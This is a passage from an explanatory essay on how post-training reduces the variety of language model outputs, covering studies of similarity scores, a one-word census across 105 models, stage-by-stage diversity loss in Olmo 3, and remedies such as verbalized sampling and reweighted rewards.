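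Any two answers to the same question have a good deal in common, so a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it sounds. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, though less than the raw figures suggest.

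Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. In their test, 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their metaphors for it, but people have used that comparison since ancient Greece. They tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of measuring similarity by asking for single words. He gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models named "oak" as the tree 95% of the time. When asked for any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

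For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples of each category in an earlier study. The most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers, but only 36% of the students' first answers. For example, only 31% of students named an oak first when listing trees. Unlike the models, the students were listing as many examples as they could, and they all came from one country around 2004. A broader group would probably have varied more, widening the gap.

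Newer models are sometimes less conventional than older ones. Parikh scored each model by how unusual its one-word answers were among those of all the other models, with each extra point meaning that the answers were half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although Claude Opus 5.5 stayed near the bottom at 1.35. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases. A developer can evidently release a more capable model that is also less conventional, but one-word answers don't show whether its stories vary more too.

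### Errors removed and alternatives lost

If training removes only wrong answers, losing variety is an improvement. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

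The Think version learned from example answers by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned copy and then learned from a wider range of examples. RL-Zero began with reinforcement learning, without the examples or the preference training. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
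|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Copying two similar teachers is a more likely cause of Think's large loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning than raters' taste, which can't directly explain it because that stage uses no ratings. The teachers' own training may have narrowed their answers first, though. Parikh also found the largest change at this stage. In a larger Olmo model, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer across his 105 models from 23% to 54%, and later training raised it only to 57%. Some of the increase during fine-tuning came from learning to answer questions at all. The base model also already leaned towards the common answers, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

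Karouzos and colleagues then looked only at correct answers, in the tasks where they could check them, to measure how much of the lost variety was a loss of correct alternatives. The share was 83% when models had to follow exact formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another, where training had mostly removed mistakes.

Dependability requires removing mistakes, and no designer should want back the variety that mistakes provided. The loss of correct alternatives is a side effect. It could come from raters' taste, too few sources of example answers, or a training method that makes a slightly preferred answer almost the only one a model gives. The experiments don't establish how much each cause contributes, and the contributions probably differ between models.

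The RL-Zero results don't settle whether a model can be both accurate and varied. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Unlike Think, it wasn't trained on example answers, which may be how Think learned to solve the problems reliably. West and Potts similarly found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse at tasks that require unpredictable output. They say only that the trade-off may be fundamental, since a correlation among a few versions of one model can't establish that it is.

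### More options or more bad ones

Creative work has no list of correct answers, so the value of a lost alternative is harder to judge. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that 16 stories from the Olmo base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 after training. But a language model judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge had similar training and may have the same bias toward conventional writing, although the readers in the poetry experiment also seldom preferred the base model's poems.

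An individual user may therefore be better off with the conventional story, even if readers as a whole are worse off. Parikh cites research in which writers who had help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more alike. A test that rates stories one at a time will measure the improvement but not the similarity.

On questions with a right answer, variety can make a system more dependable. One common technique, voting, asks a model the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer. It works best when the mistakes differ. Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo versions that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the version with more varied correct answers and by 7 for the other. On questions designed to catch popular misconceptions, voting made every version less accurate, because the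 most frequent answer was often the misconception.

These studies mostly cover short English texts, simple games, mathematics and programming. None followed writers through a long project or examined credit models, where two identical applications should get the same score.

### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. A model that tells the same coffee joke every time will usually tell five different ones if asked for five, since a list of identical jokes would be a strange reply. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a version of this request in which the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. It argues that the most typical reply to such a request is a spread of answers like the one the base model learned.

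The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

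For jokes, nearly all the benefit came from asking for a list, while the probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. In tests with GPT-4o and a small Llama model, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. *Verbalized Sampling* found that asking for several answers at once also lowered their quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Having the larger models reason before writing the list avoided this loss.

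Rewording a request for a single answer is a less reliable way to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say. The most common idea's share of the metaphors they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and many more metaphors became impossible to classify. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian, so the models had largely replaced one common answer with another.

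Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. Their experiment tested only one such change, stopping Think from reasoning before it answered. This restored almost no variety and made the answers less accurate. The results from asking for lists suggest that much of the variety survives training but that an ordinary request doesn't bring it out.

Developers can also change the training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from many models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each result by that result's probability, so that a good but rare answer receives a larger reward than an equally good common one. Training then makes answers likely in proportion to their original reward, instead of concentrating on the best. *PRISM* (2026), a method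 that trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, preserved variety during later training in mathematics and programming.

These results are evidence against an inherent conflict between dependable and varied output, at least for writing and problem-solving. Some methods of increasing variety still reduce quality, and others need new training. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company can reword requests inside its product without involving the user. A writing tool could request five plots from its model and show the novelist all of them, while a medical tool built on the same model could show a parent a single dose.
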